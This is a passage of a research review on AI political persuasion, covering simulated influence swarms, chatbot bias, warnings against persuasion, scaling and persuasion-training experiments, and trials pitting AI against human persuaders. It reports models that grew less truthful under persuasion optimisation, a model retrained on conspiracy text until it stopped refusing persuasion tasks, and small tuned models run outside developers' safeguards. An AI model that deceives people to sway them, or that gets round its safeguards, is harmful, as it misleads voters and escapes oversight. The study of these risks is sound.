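The technical parts of this are plausible with current models, but Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional on platforms that reward engagement and do little to check where posts come from. Evidence that people conform to machines is mixed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews experiments in which robots gave their opinions before a person answered. One found no significant conformity, another found significant conformity, and a third found that children conformed while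 adults tended to resist. Participants could see that they were dealing with robots, whereas a swarm would be designed to pass as human, so these experiments may understate a swarm's effect.

### Simulations with LLM agents

Testing a swarm on a real community would be unethical, so researchers use simulated ones. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 LLM agents play a naming game much like Centola's. Committed minorities could also overturn a convention here, but the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name was already in place.

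The tipping point also depends on where the committed agents sit in the network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that followed choice patterns extracted from four LLMs. In the most unequal network, where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, the median tipping point was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they held the least connected positions.

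This is a problem for Schroeder and colleagues' suggestion that swarms could work from the edges of a social network. A new fake account has few followers, so it starts in one of the positions where tipping was hardest. Buying, hacking or persuading popular accounts would be much more effective, but cheap text does not make any of those easy.

The expected advantage of swarms also depends on many voices persuading better than one. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), Usman and Williamson tested this by varying the number of accounts while keeping the number of messages fixed. Twelve LLM agents discussed a policy for six rounds and saw one hostile post per round, either always from the same account or from four accounts in rotation. On a scale from −3 to +3, four accounts moved opinion 0.06 points more than one account did across four smaller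 models, and 0.04 points less across three larger models. Neither difference was statistically significant. If people respond the same way, a swarm's advantage comes from reaching more of them more often.

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated a whole influence campaign, with 1,000 AI operators and 10,000 simulated civilians on a social media platform. Compared with runs without operators, the campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points on a 0–10 scale and support for eating insects by 0.132. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. But a preset formula determines how far each post shifts a civilian's views. It multiplies seven factors, including the post's persuasiveness as rated by an LLM, the civilian's trust in the source and a fixed update rate. A higher update rate would produce larger effects, so, as Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge,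 these figures don't measure how persuasive a real campaign would be.

| Simulation | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Passaro and colleagues | How each LLM chooses a name, given its last five interactions | The network, the length of memory, and committed agents that never give in |
| Usman and Williamson | The positions LLM agents state after reading a feed | The agents' personalities, the size of the feed, and equal exposure to hostile posts |
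| Olejnik and colleagues | Which simulated civilians see and pass on which posts | How far each post changes a civilian's mind |

These simulations measure how language models behave, and none of them uses an estimate of persuadability from experiments on people. They are useful for comparing mechanisms, such as central and peripheral accounts of persuasion, but they cannot locate a tipping point in a human population. Even in simulations, coordinated influence does not always keep growing. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports belief shifts that stabilise quickly, as they would if R were below 1.

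### People and AI agents in one group

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people in groups with AI agents that had nothing to promote. The members of each group of 24 met in random pairs for 40 rounds, described the same abstract shape and tried to match their partner's description. At the end, descriptions in a group that was one-eighth AI were 8% more alike than in an all-human group. They were 23% less alike when the group was one-third AI, and 14.5% less alike when it was half AI. With three-quarters AI, agreement was high again, but now the humans had moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape.

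The effect of adding agents therefore changed direction as their number grew. It also depended on the agents' capability. When Chen, Liu and colleagues repeated the one-third condition with a smaller model from the same family, agreement rose to about the level of the one-eighth group, and the agents had less influence on the ideas in the final descriptions. The smaller model influenced the humans less because it could not keep its descriptions consistent from round to round.

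People said they were less willing to adopt wording from a partner they believed to be AI, by about half a point on a five-point scale. This reluctance disappeared in the group that was mostly AI, although people there agreed less with the final description. They seem to have conformed without being persuaded, but the group included only six humans, so the finding needs a larger test.

### Learning from user reactions

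The technology can also create a feedback loop, in which a system sends out several versions of a message, measures how people react, and produces more of what worked. If the new messages are more persuasive, they attract more reactions, which give the system more data to learn from.

Some evidence supports the middle of this loop. When El and Zou optimised models on the votes of a simulated audience, the models won more votes and became less truthful. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could run millions of small tests, but this is a projection. In Usman and Williamson's simulation, agents that saw a feed of other agents' posts, ranked by likes, ended up writing slightly more alike than agents that saw no posts. The increase was only about 0.01 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and the comparison does not separate the effect of ranking from the effect of seeing other posts.

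Testing more messages has diminishing returns. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve and the tests are perfectly accurate, the best of 1,000 messages is about 3.2 standard deviations more persuasive than the average, and the best of a million is about 4.9. Testing a thousand times as many messages therefore increases the gain over the average by only about half, unless the system can use the winners to write better candidates.

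Real tests are also quite imperfect, and even Coppock and colleagues' experiments were too small to rank advertisements that differ slightly in their effect on votes. Clicks and likes are much easier to collect than evidence of persuasion, so an automated system will probably learn from those. It will then get better at attracting attention, which increases reach, but it will change more minds per exposure only to the extent that people like what persuades them.

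### AI text in training data and search results

A campaign can also target AI models by publishing large numbers of articles that AI companies collect as training data or that chatbots find when they search the web. The chatbots repeat the articles' claims, some users believe them, and those users or their chatbots write new text containing the same claims.

Schroeder and colleagues offer evidence for the first step. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that the articles are meant for the programs that gather text for AI. This shows that somebody thinks the strategy is worth trying. Its success depends on how well developers filter their data and how much other text exists on the subject, so obscure topics are probably the most vulnerable.

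The loop would grow explosively only if each false article led, through chatbots and their users, to more than one new article as influential as the first. But most people who read a chatbot's answer publish nothing. The loop is also slow when it runs through training, because each cycle has to wait for a developer to train a model on new data. Search results could make it faster, because a chatbot can quote an article soon after it appears.

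### Relying on chatbots for political information

More people could start getting political information from chatbots whose answers favor one political side. If those answers changed users' opinions, and the change made them trust and use the chatbot more, each conversation would lead to others.

*Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes an experiment that found political leanings in chatbots. The chatbots recommended Danish parties to fictitious voters built from real candidates' answers to a questionnaire. They recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some models never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice.

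University of Washington researchers asked Democrats and Republicans to make political decisions with the help of a standard, liberal or conservative version of ChatGPT. Members of both parties leaned towards the bias of the version they used. The influence need not be deliberate. *AI's hidden bias*, an AlphaGalileo summary of work by Matthew Shu and colleagues, reports that asking a chatbot for historical facts could shift opinions even when the facts were accurate. The effects were modest, but senior author Daniel Karell said they "could compound" with frequent use.

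None of these studies tests the last step, in which a change of opinion leads to more use. Without that step there is no loop, and the small effects of each answer add up in proportion to the number of questions a person asks, or more slowly if later answers have less effect. Wider use would still reach more people, and if most chatbots lean the same way, their effects would add up across the population instead of cancelling out.

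### Distrust

Other feedback loops reduce persuasion as it grows. If people notice that chatbots are trying to influence them, or hear politicians say so, they may resist. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of such accusations on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves, and discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds. The chatbot had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

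Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and another read that AI models have biases that companies try to correct. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards the party they opposed. The fourth saw a stronger version of that message, with a picture of Sam Altman beside a politician from the opposing party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan message and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the messages reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% after the stronger message. People who saw the stronger message wrote more and argued more, rather than disengaging.

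They were also 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. If they then used it less, distrust would reduce the total effect by lowering both the number of conversations and the effect of each one. But DiGiuseppe and Robison measured only stated willingness, and people may keep using a chatbot they distrust because it is convenient.

Accusations of bias also do not have to be true to work, and here they made accurate information less persuasive. Distrust limits honest persuaders as well as dishonest ones, so a politician could use such accusations against any chatbot that gives unwelcome answers.

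### Recognising AI persuasion

A general warning about persuasion can work without mentioning a party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that LLMs can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. All participants then had a conversation of at least three exchanges with a model trying to change their minds.

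In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the shift by 1.81 points on a 0–100 scale that combined four attitude questions and a donation decision. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance. Among participants who were also told which side the model would argue for, the reduction was similar, at 3.50 points.

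Pooling the two experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48.1% (95% CI 36.8% to 59.5%). Unwarned participants moved by 8.42 points on average. Some of that movement might have happened without the chatbot, because the experiments had no control group that it didn't try to persuade, but participants were randomly assigned to be warned or not. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI.

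Just knowing that AI wrote a message seems to offer no such protection. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points. Labelling the messages as the work of an AI or a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the labels. People may discount a message when they suspect a motive behind it, and the label "AI-generated" does not suggest one.

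Warnings could turn an explosive loop into a limited one. If R is 1.5, each round is 50% larger than the last. A 48% cut, applied to every conversation, would lower R to 0.78, and the loop would multiply the original effect by about 4.5 and stop. The 28% cut from DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger message would lower R only to 1.08, so growth would continue, but more slowly. Participants in both studies read the warning just before they talked to the chatbot, but a notice that people see every day might soon lose its effect.

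A permanent notice is also not a feedback loop, because it does not get stronger as persuasion increases. A feedback loop would require people to notice the increase, which is harder if the persuasion is covert. A swarm that passes for human might therefore avoid much of this resistance, at least until someone exposes it.

### Counter-messages and departures

When a campaign starts to work, its rivals have a reason to respond, so counter-messages should increase along with persuasion. These messages don't have to answer the campaign's arguments. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a short message about the source undid more than a quarter of the effect of a three-round conversation, so attacking the source is a defence that takes little effort.

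Schroeder and colleagues doubt that honest campaigns can match malicious swarms message for message. Platforms often reward outrage and fear, and honest campaigners will not impersonate people or deceive them. If they are right, the two sides' effects would not cancel out even with equal access to AI.

People can also leave public platforms for private groups. Schroeder and colleagues describe users doing this as they lose trust in platforms where artificial accounts are hard to tell from real ones. Public campaigns can then no longer reach them, but they also hear from fewer people who disagree with them. Platforms lose money when users leave, so they have some incentive to limit manipulation, though perhaps only to the level that users will tolerate.

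Leaving a chatbot could have a similar double effect. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* raises the possibility that chatbots will split along ideological lines. A conservative who leaves a liberal chatbot is no longer exposed to its influence. If they switch to a conservative one, it will mostly reinforce what they already think, and they may trust it more.

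## Experiments that compare larger, newer and specially trained models

Each of these feedback loops starts with the effect of a single exposure. If better models change more minds per conversation, every round of the loop is larger. Researchers can measure this effect by randomly assigning people to different models. The results depend on whether a "better" model is larger, newer or specially trained to persuade.

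### Larger models and single messages

For *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten US political issues. They assigned 25,982 Americans to read a message from a model, a message from a human researcher or nothing, and then asked how much they agreed with the policy in question. The models differed greatly in their number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training.

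Messages from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved agreement by 5.8 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points.

Direct comparisons between models suggest that the largest models gain even less persuasiveness from scale than the logarithmic curve predicts. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the leading models at the time, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. If the leading models had 300 billion parameters, as Hackenburg and colleagues assumed, the curve would put them 4.7 points ahead.

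To find out why size helped, the researchers checked whether each message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 on this test had no estimated persuasive effect. Size no longer made a significant difference after the researchers adjusted for this score, so larger models seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they more often did what the researchers asked. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness.

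The leading models already had perfect scores for coherence and staying on topic, so Hackenburg and colleagues expected larger models to be only slightly more persuasive. But this test would not distinguish between two coherent, on-topic messages even if one argued much better than the other. The analysis was also exploratory. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody had trained them to persuade, so the experiment is now better evidence about how weak models become competent than about how competent models improve.

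### Holding post-training constant

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues; final version in *Science*, December 2025) tested conversations rather than single messages. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement on a 0–100 scale before and after, and the effects are differences from a control group in points on that scale.

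The models were more persuasive in conversation than in a written message. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved attitudes by 6.1 points, and talking to the same model moved them 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved attitudes by 6.9 points and conversation moved them 3.6 points more. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

Comparing commercial models cannot isolate the effect of scale. After the initial training on text, developers train their models to converse and follow instructions, which is called post-training. If a larger model is more persuasive, either kind of training could be the reason. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave the same post-training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations, to open models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They measured scale as compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the initial training,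 which rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of text.

Among these uniformly trained models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points. Across all the models, including commercial ones, each tenfold increase added 1.59. A more flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better than a logarithmic one. The 2.9 points in the message experiment were for a tenfold increase in parameters, so they are not directly comparable with these slopes. A model with ten times the parameters usually trains on more text as well, so it needs more than ten times the compute.

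Scale explained much less about the commercial models, where a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of only 0.32 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved attitudes by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although GPT-4.5 probably took more than five times as much compute and Grok 3 more than twelve times as much.

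### A thousand times more compute

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most capable models of the time moved attitudes by 10.6 points. They project that ten times the compute would add 1.59 points and a hundred times would add 3.19. The table extends the projection to a thousandfold increase, using each of the three slopes.

| Models used to estimate the slope | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain from a thousandfold increase (95% interval) | Total effect |
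|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 4.8 (3.2 to 6.4) | 15.4 |
| Uniform post-training | 1.83 | 5.5 (4.3 to 6.8) | 16.1 |
| Commercial models | 0.32 | 1.0 (−3.5 to 5.6) | 11.6 |

If compute grew fivefold a year, a thousandfold increase would take a little over four years. On the first slope, the effect of a conversation would grow by about 1.1 points a year. If the conversations reached the same number of people and their effects lasted as long, the total shift in opinion would be 45% larger after the thousandfold increase. Doubling the effect through compute alone would take more than four million times as much compute.

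These figures may be too high. The smallest models had only half a billion parameters, and part of the slope may come from the difference between models that can barely hold a conversation and models that can. Once models can hold a conversation, that source of improvement ends, as it did in the message experiment. There may also be a limit to how much one conversation can change a person's views, whichever model is used.

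They may also be too low as forecasts for future models, because compute is an imperfect measure of capability. It counts only the initial training, so it leaves out post-training and any extra computation a model uses to reason before it answers. It also misses improvements in data and training methods that produce a better model from the same compute. The compute figures for commercial models are outside estimates. The GPT-4.5 estimate is based on industry insiders' suggestion that the model took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

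Two versions of GPT-4o came out seven months apart and probably had the same initial training, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. On the curve for all models, a gain of that size would require about 160 times as much compute. The curve describes the effect of increasing compute alone, but developers also change other things when they build new models.

### Training a model to persuade

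Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically for persuasion, in two ways. The first was to train a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This had no significant effect.

The second method used a separate model, trained on 56,283 conversations, to predict how much a reply would change a participant's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the participant's mind most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect that the open models had without it. Across the study, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

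The gain made a small model competitive. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the effect of Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o, which had taken about 50 times as much compute. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a campaign could use one without depending on a large developer or its safeguards.

Choosing among replies helped commercial models much less, adding 0.6 points to an average of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so choosing among them makes less difference. In this form, the method helps weak persuaders more than strong ones. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o shows that strong models can still improve through post-training, but developers do not publish enough about their methods for outsiders to tell which change caused the gap.

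*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026) reports results that differ from earlier findings about which training works. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in three stages. They first used text from conspiracy websites, which stopped the model from refusing requests to persuade. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments, to make it favour the more persuasive one. In the experiment, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues from one of the three resulting versions, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source.

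Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy stage. The final stage, in which the model learned from comparisons, added 0.03, which was not significant. In the levers study, learning from comparisons worked and imitation did not.

The first difference may be due to the models' starting points. The models in the levers study could already converse competently, while Dalmiere and colleagues started from a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites, and good examples may have restored its ability to argue a case. Their final training stage reused data from the stage before, so the model may have had little new to learn from it, which could explain the second difference.

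Dalmiere and colleagues also found that GPT-4's texts persuaded people no more than neutral texts did, which is hard to reconcile with the 6.1 points for GPT-4o's messages in the levers study. They did not preregister the experiment, and it tested only static texts from one small family of models. The experiment is reasonable evidence that imitation can help some models, but weak evidence that learning from comparisons doesn't help.

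### Prompts and accuracy

Changing a model's instructions is much cheaper than retraining it. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven more specific strategies. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect by 27%, from 8.3 points with the simple instruction to 10.6. Appealing to the participant's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the other person's views.

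The researchers then estimated the combined effect of the best model, prompt and training, plus personalisation, which added little. The most persuasive combinations moved attitudes by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. The average is slightly higher than the 15.4 points projected for a thousandfold increase in compute, and reaching it required only models that already existed in 2025.

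More persuasive conversations contained less accurate claims. The researchers used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the model was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across conversations.

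The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. More likely, a model that has to produce many facts gets more of them wrong. Someone who asked only for a persuasive chatbot could therefore mislead many people without intending to.

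Among the models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive. The losses in accuracy came from prompts and post-training, which also produced the largest gains in persuasion.

### Newer models and campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in two experiments. The chatbots discussed either raising the US minimum wage to $15 an hour or letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Effects were measured as changes in the percentage of people who took the chatbot's side, so they are not directly comparable with the levers study's results, which are in points on a 0–100 scale.

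In the first experiment, in August 2025, conversations raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 pp on average, compared with 13.5 pp for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, conversations moved opinion by 13.6 pp. A technical fault blanked out the campaign video for that issue, so the researchers put its effect at 5.9 pp by adapting an estimate from an earlier experiment. In their earlier work with an older model, chatbots had been only as persuasive as advertisements.

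The result shows that a conversation with one of these models can be more persuasive than a typical advertisement among people who sit through both. But a conversation takes much longer than a short video, so the chatbot may not be more persuasive per minute.

The second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models from three of the four developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 pp, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. Claude had also come first in August. But the order depended on the prompt, as the November results show:

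| Model | Simple prompt (pp) | Information prompt (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The information prompt was the one that had worked best in the levers study. It helped Claude and Grok, but it nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, which had been the most persuasive model with the simple prompt. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with it in August, with an effect of 12.7 pp instead of 17.1 pp.

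To look for an explanation, Chen, Kalla and Le had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. With the simple prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to suggest concrete actions, such as calling a representative. Opinions changed more in conversations where the chatbot did this, and less in those where it rebutted the participant. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may suggest actions because the person already seems convinced. Still, the reversal means that a prompt that works on one generation of models may not work on the next.

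### Whether a new generation fits the old curve

The difference between the two experiments' results is not a reliable measure of how much three months of progress added, because the designs differed. In August the chatbots argued for the same side of each issue whatever the participant thought, while in November they always argued against the participant's existing view. Grok 4 was tested in both experiments, and its effect fell from 18.8 pp to 12.0 pp on tuition and from 12.7 pp to 10.7 pp on the minimum wage. Because the model was the same, the change in design or in the participants probably explains most of the drop.

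Grok 4 was tested in both August and November, so it provides a rough baseline for the other models. On the minimum wage, the average effect of the other three models was 1.2 percentage points larger than Grok 4's in August, and that of their successors was 4.2 points larger in November. This suggests an improvement of about 3 points. But the standard error on each model's effect was between 1.1 and 1.4 points, so much of the difference could be chance. The comparison also assumes that the change in design affected every model equally.

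If the improvement is real, and if the two scales were comparable, it would correspond to an almost 80-fold increase in compute on the levers curve. The developers have not published compute figures for these models, but such a large increase between successive releases is unlikely. Better post-training or reasoning would be a more plausible cause. The data therefore cannot confirm or refute the levers curve, but they are another reason not to forecast from compute alone.

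Chen, Kalla and Le go further, concluding that recent gains in general capability have substantially increased political persuasiveness. But Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall in both of their experiments, even though its developer, xAI, reported that it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. That was about double the score of a leading OpenAI model released three months earlier.

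Other evidence supports a link between capability and persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in which models tried to change people's opinions on nine controversial topics. More capable models were much more successful, and models trained to reason did especially well. This result is compatible with diminishing returns to compute, because persuasion could rise steadily with capability while each further gain in capability takes far more compute than the last.

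### AI systems as the audience

Experiments on thousands of people are slow and expensive, and new models often come out before the results do. Many researchers therefore have one AI system try to persuade another. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tested seven models this way, with Llama 3.1 8B as the listener. After three rounds of argument, the increase in the listener's support for a claim ranged from 0.23 points on a seven-point scale with Qwen2.5-7B to 1.27 points with DeepSeek-R1.

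Cheng and You conclude that persuasiveness improves with size, but the models they compared also differ in other ways. Within the Llama family, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.44 and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.42. Training could account for much of the larger gap. When they trained a model with only 3 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, its score rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It also became more persuasive to listeners it had not trained against.

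*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) compared Qwen models of four sizes, from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models were only marginally more persuasive, and sometimes slightly less, while the size of the model being persuaded mattered far more.

The choice of listener can change the result more than the choice of persuader. In Cheng and You's tests, a single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama 3.1 8B by 0.23 points, Qwen2.5-7B by 0.71 and Mistral 7B by 1.48. With Llama as the listener, the weakest and strongest persuaders were about 0.2 points apart on single messages. The effect on Mistral was about six times the effect on Llama, and the test doesn't show which listener responds most like a human.

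People are likely to react differently, because an AI listener reads every word and has no party loyalty. It also has no distractions, so the test cannot measure whether a message would hold a person's attention. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review transcripts, and their judgments suggested that the listener usually changed its opinion in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. The study did not measure whether the same arguments changed the reviewers' own minds.

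Tests with AI audiences also rank models differently from one another. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same 15 models. Most used an AI listener, and the others used an automated scorer to rate the text. The researchers compared the rankings using a correlation, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation among the eight reliable tests was 0.25 across all the models and 0.00 across the five most advanced.

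The test results were consistent mainly in showing that the smallest models were poor persuaders. Forecasts depend on how the best models compare, and the results differed on that. Repeating the tests produced much the same rankings, so the disagreement was not mainly random error. Some tests also seem to measure little beyond general ability. In one, models argued for opinions on social and political issues, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90 with scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following.

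Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Dementaviciute and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure to persuade, and the more capable models often declined tasks that involved deception. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused every round of a game in which it had to trick the listener into saying a secret word.

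A model can also refuse a task without saying so. In a test that asked models to argue for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its answers. When it did argue for the falsehood, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. Its low overall score was therefore due more to these refusals than to a lack of persuasive ability. Developers can measure willingness and ability separately by testing a model before its final safety training, but outside researchers can usually test only the released version.

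## Experiments that set AI against human persuaders

A campaign can't learn from a ranking of models whether any of them would do better than the people it already employs. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

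In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, such as raising the state pension age or banning social media for under-16s. They then exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. The persuader was randomly assigned to be either a human or one of several leading AI models, and participants did not know which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Effects are measured relative to that control group, in points on a 0–100 scale that averages the answers to three questions.

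### Laypeople, canvassers and debaters

| Persuader | Background and preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of the public recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations; a week to prepare | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | Winners of a four-round online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
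| Elite debaters | World-championship debaters who chose their issues, researched them and practised | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | Elite debaters after training against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | Leading models with instructions to argue from facts and evidence | about 13.9 |

The human persuaders had good financial reasons to try hard. Canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners, and experts could earn bonuses of £1,000. Before the first experiment, the debaters each held about five practice conversations, without feedback on how persuasive they had been. After the debaters lost, the researchers gave them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 5.6 points to 4.2.

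Skill matters among human persuaders. Coached debaters had twice the effect of ordinary people, and AI had three times the effect. In a separate experiment, AI outperformed the canvassers by 5.9 points.

Some of the AI's lead may come from the format of the experiments. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed people who would normally paste in prepared answers. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so the result may not hold against a friend or a trusted local figure. No participant heard from an AI and a human on the same question at the same time, so the experiments compare one-sided persuaders and do not test a debate between them.

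In the first two experiments, fewer people dropped out of conversations with AI than with humans. This difference does not explain the AI's lead, which held even under the least favourable assumptions about those who left.

### An AI slowed to human speed

An AI can write several paragraphs in the time a person needs for a sentence. To find out how much this helps, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to match the elite debaters' averages from the first experiment, 51 words and 92 seconds per message.

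Delaying the replies was easy, but the models did not keep to a word limit, so the researchers reset each model's target every day to bring its running average back to 51 words. For example, a model that had averaged 60 words over the first half of its conversations got a target of 42 for the second half.

The slowed AI was only about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Its effect was about 4.2 points smaller than the normal AI's, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the normal AI. Participants rated both its arguments and how much they had learned about 11.8 points lower out of 100. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human-like.

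The researchers then compared the number of claims with the effect on attitudes across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The effect rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, which accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups' average effects (R² = 0.89). This relationship fitted about equally well among the humans alone and among the AI models alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found a remaining difference between AI and humans of at most 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

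### What more claims would add

The slowed and normal versions of the AI give a rough slope for this line. Going from 12 claims to 37 is slightly more than a tripling and goes with 4.2 points, so each tripling is worth about 4.1:

**change in effect ≈ 4.1 × log₃(new number of claims ÷ old number)**

The table extends the line beyond anything the experiments tested.

| Claims per conversation | Projected effect (points) | Time per claim in 14 minutes | Length of conversation at the AI's present pace |
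|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 13.9 | 23 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 111 | 18.0 | 8 seconds | 42 minutes |
| 333 | 22.1 | 2.5 seconds | 2 hours 6 minutes |

A faster model could gain only a little more persuasive effect by making more claims, because readers can take in only so many. Nobody can absorb a new fact every 2.5 seconds while also typing replies, and few people would stay in a conversation for two hours. A patient reader could perhaps take in three times as many claims, which would raise the effect of a conversation by about 30%. Beyond that, a better model would have to choose more convincing claims, and how much that would add can't be predicted from the number of claims.

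The line is also a reason to expect little from faster AI where messages are short by design, because a text message or social media reply has room for only one or two claims, whether a person or an AI writes it.

### Whether the claims do the persuading

All of this assumes that the claims themselves change people's minds, which the fit does not prove. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned people to persuaders and counted the claims afterwards. A persuader who makes many claims also writes more, probably knows the subject better and can answer more objections, and any of these could be what persuades people. Slowing the AI down was a true experiment, but it changed message length and waiting time as well as the number of claims, and participants who wait a minute and a half for 51 words may lose interest.

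The R² of 0.89 may also overstate how tight the relationship is for individuals. It describes 13 averages over many conversations, and averaging removes most of the differences between people.

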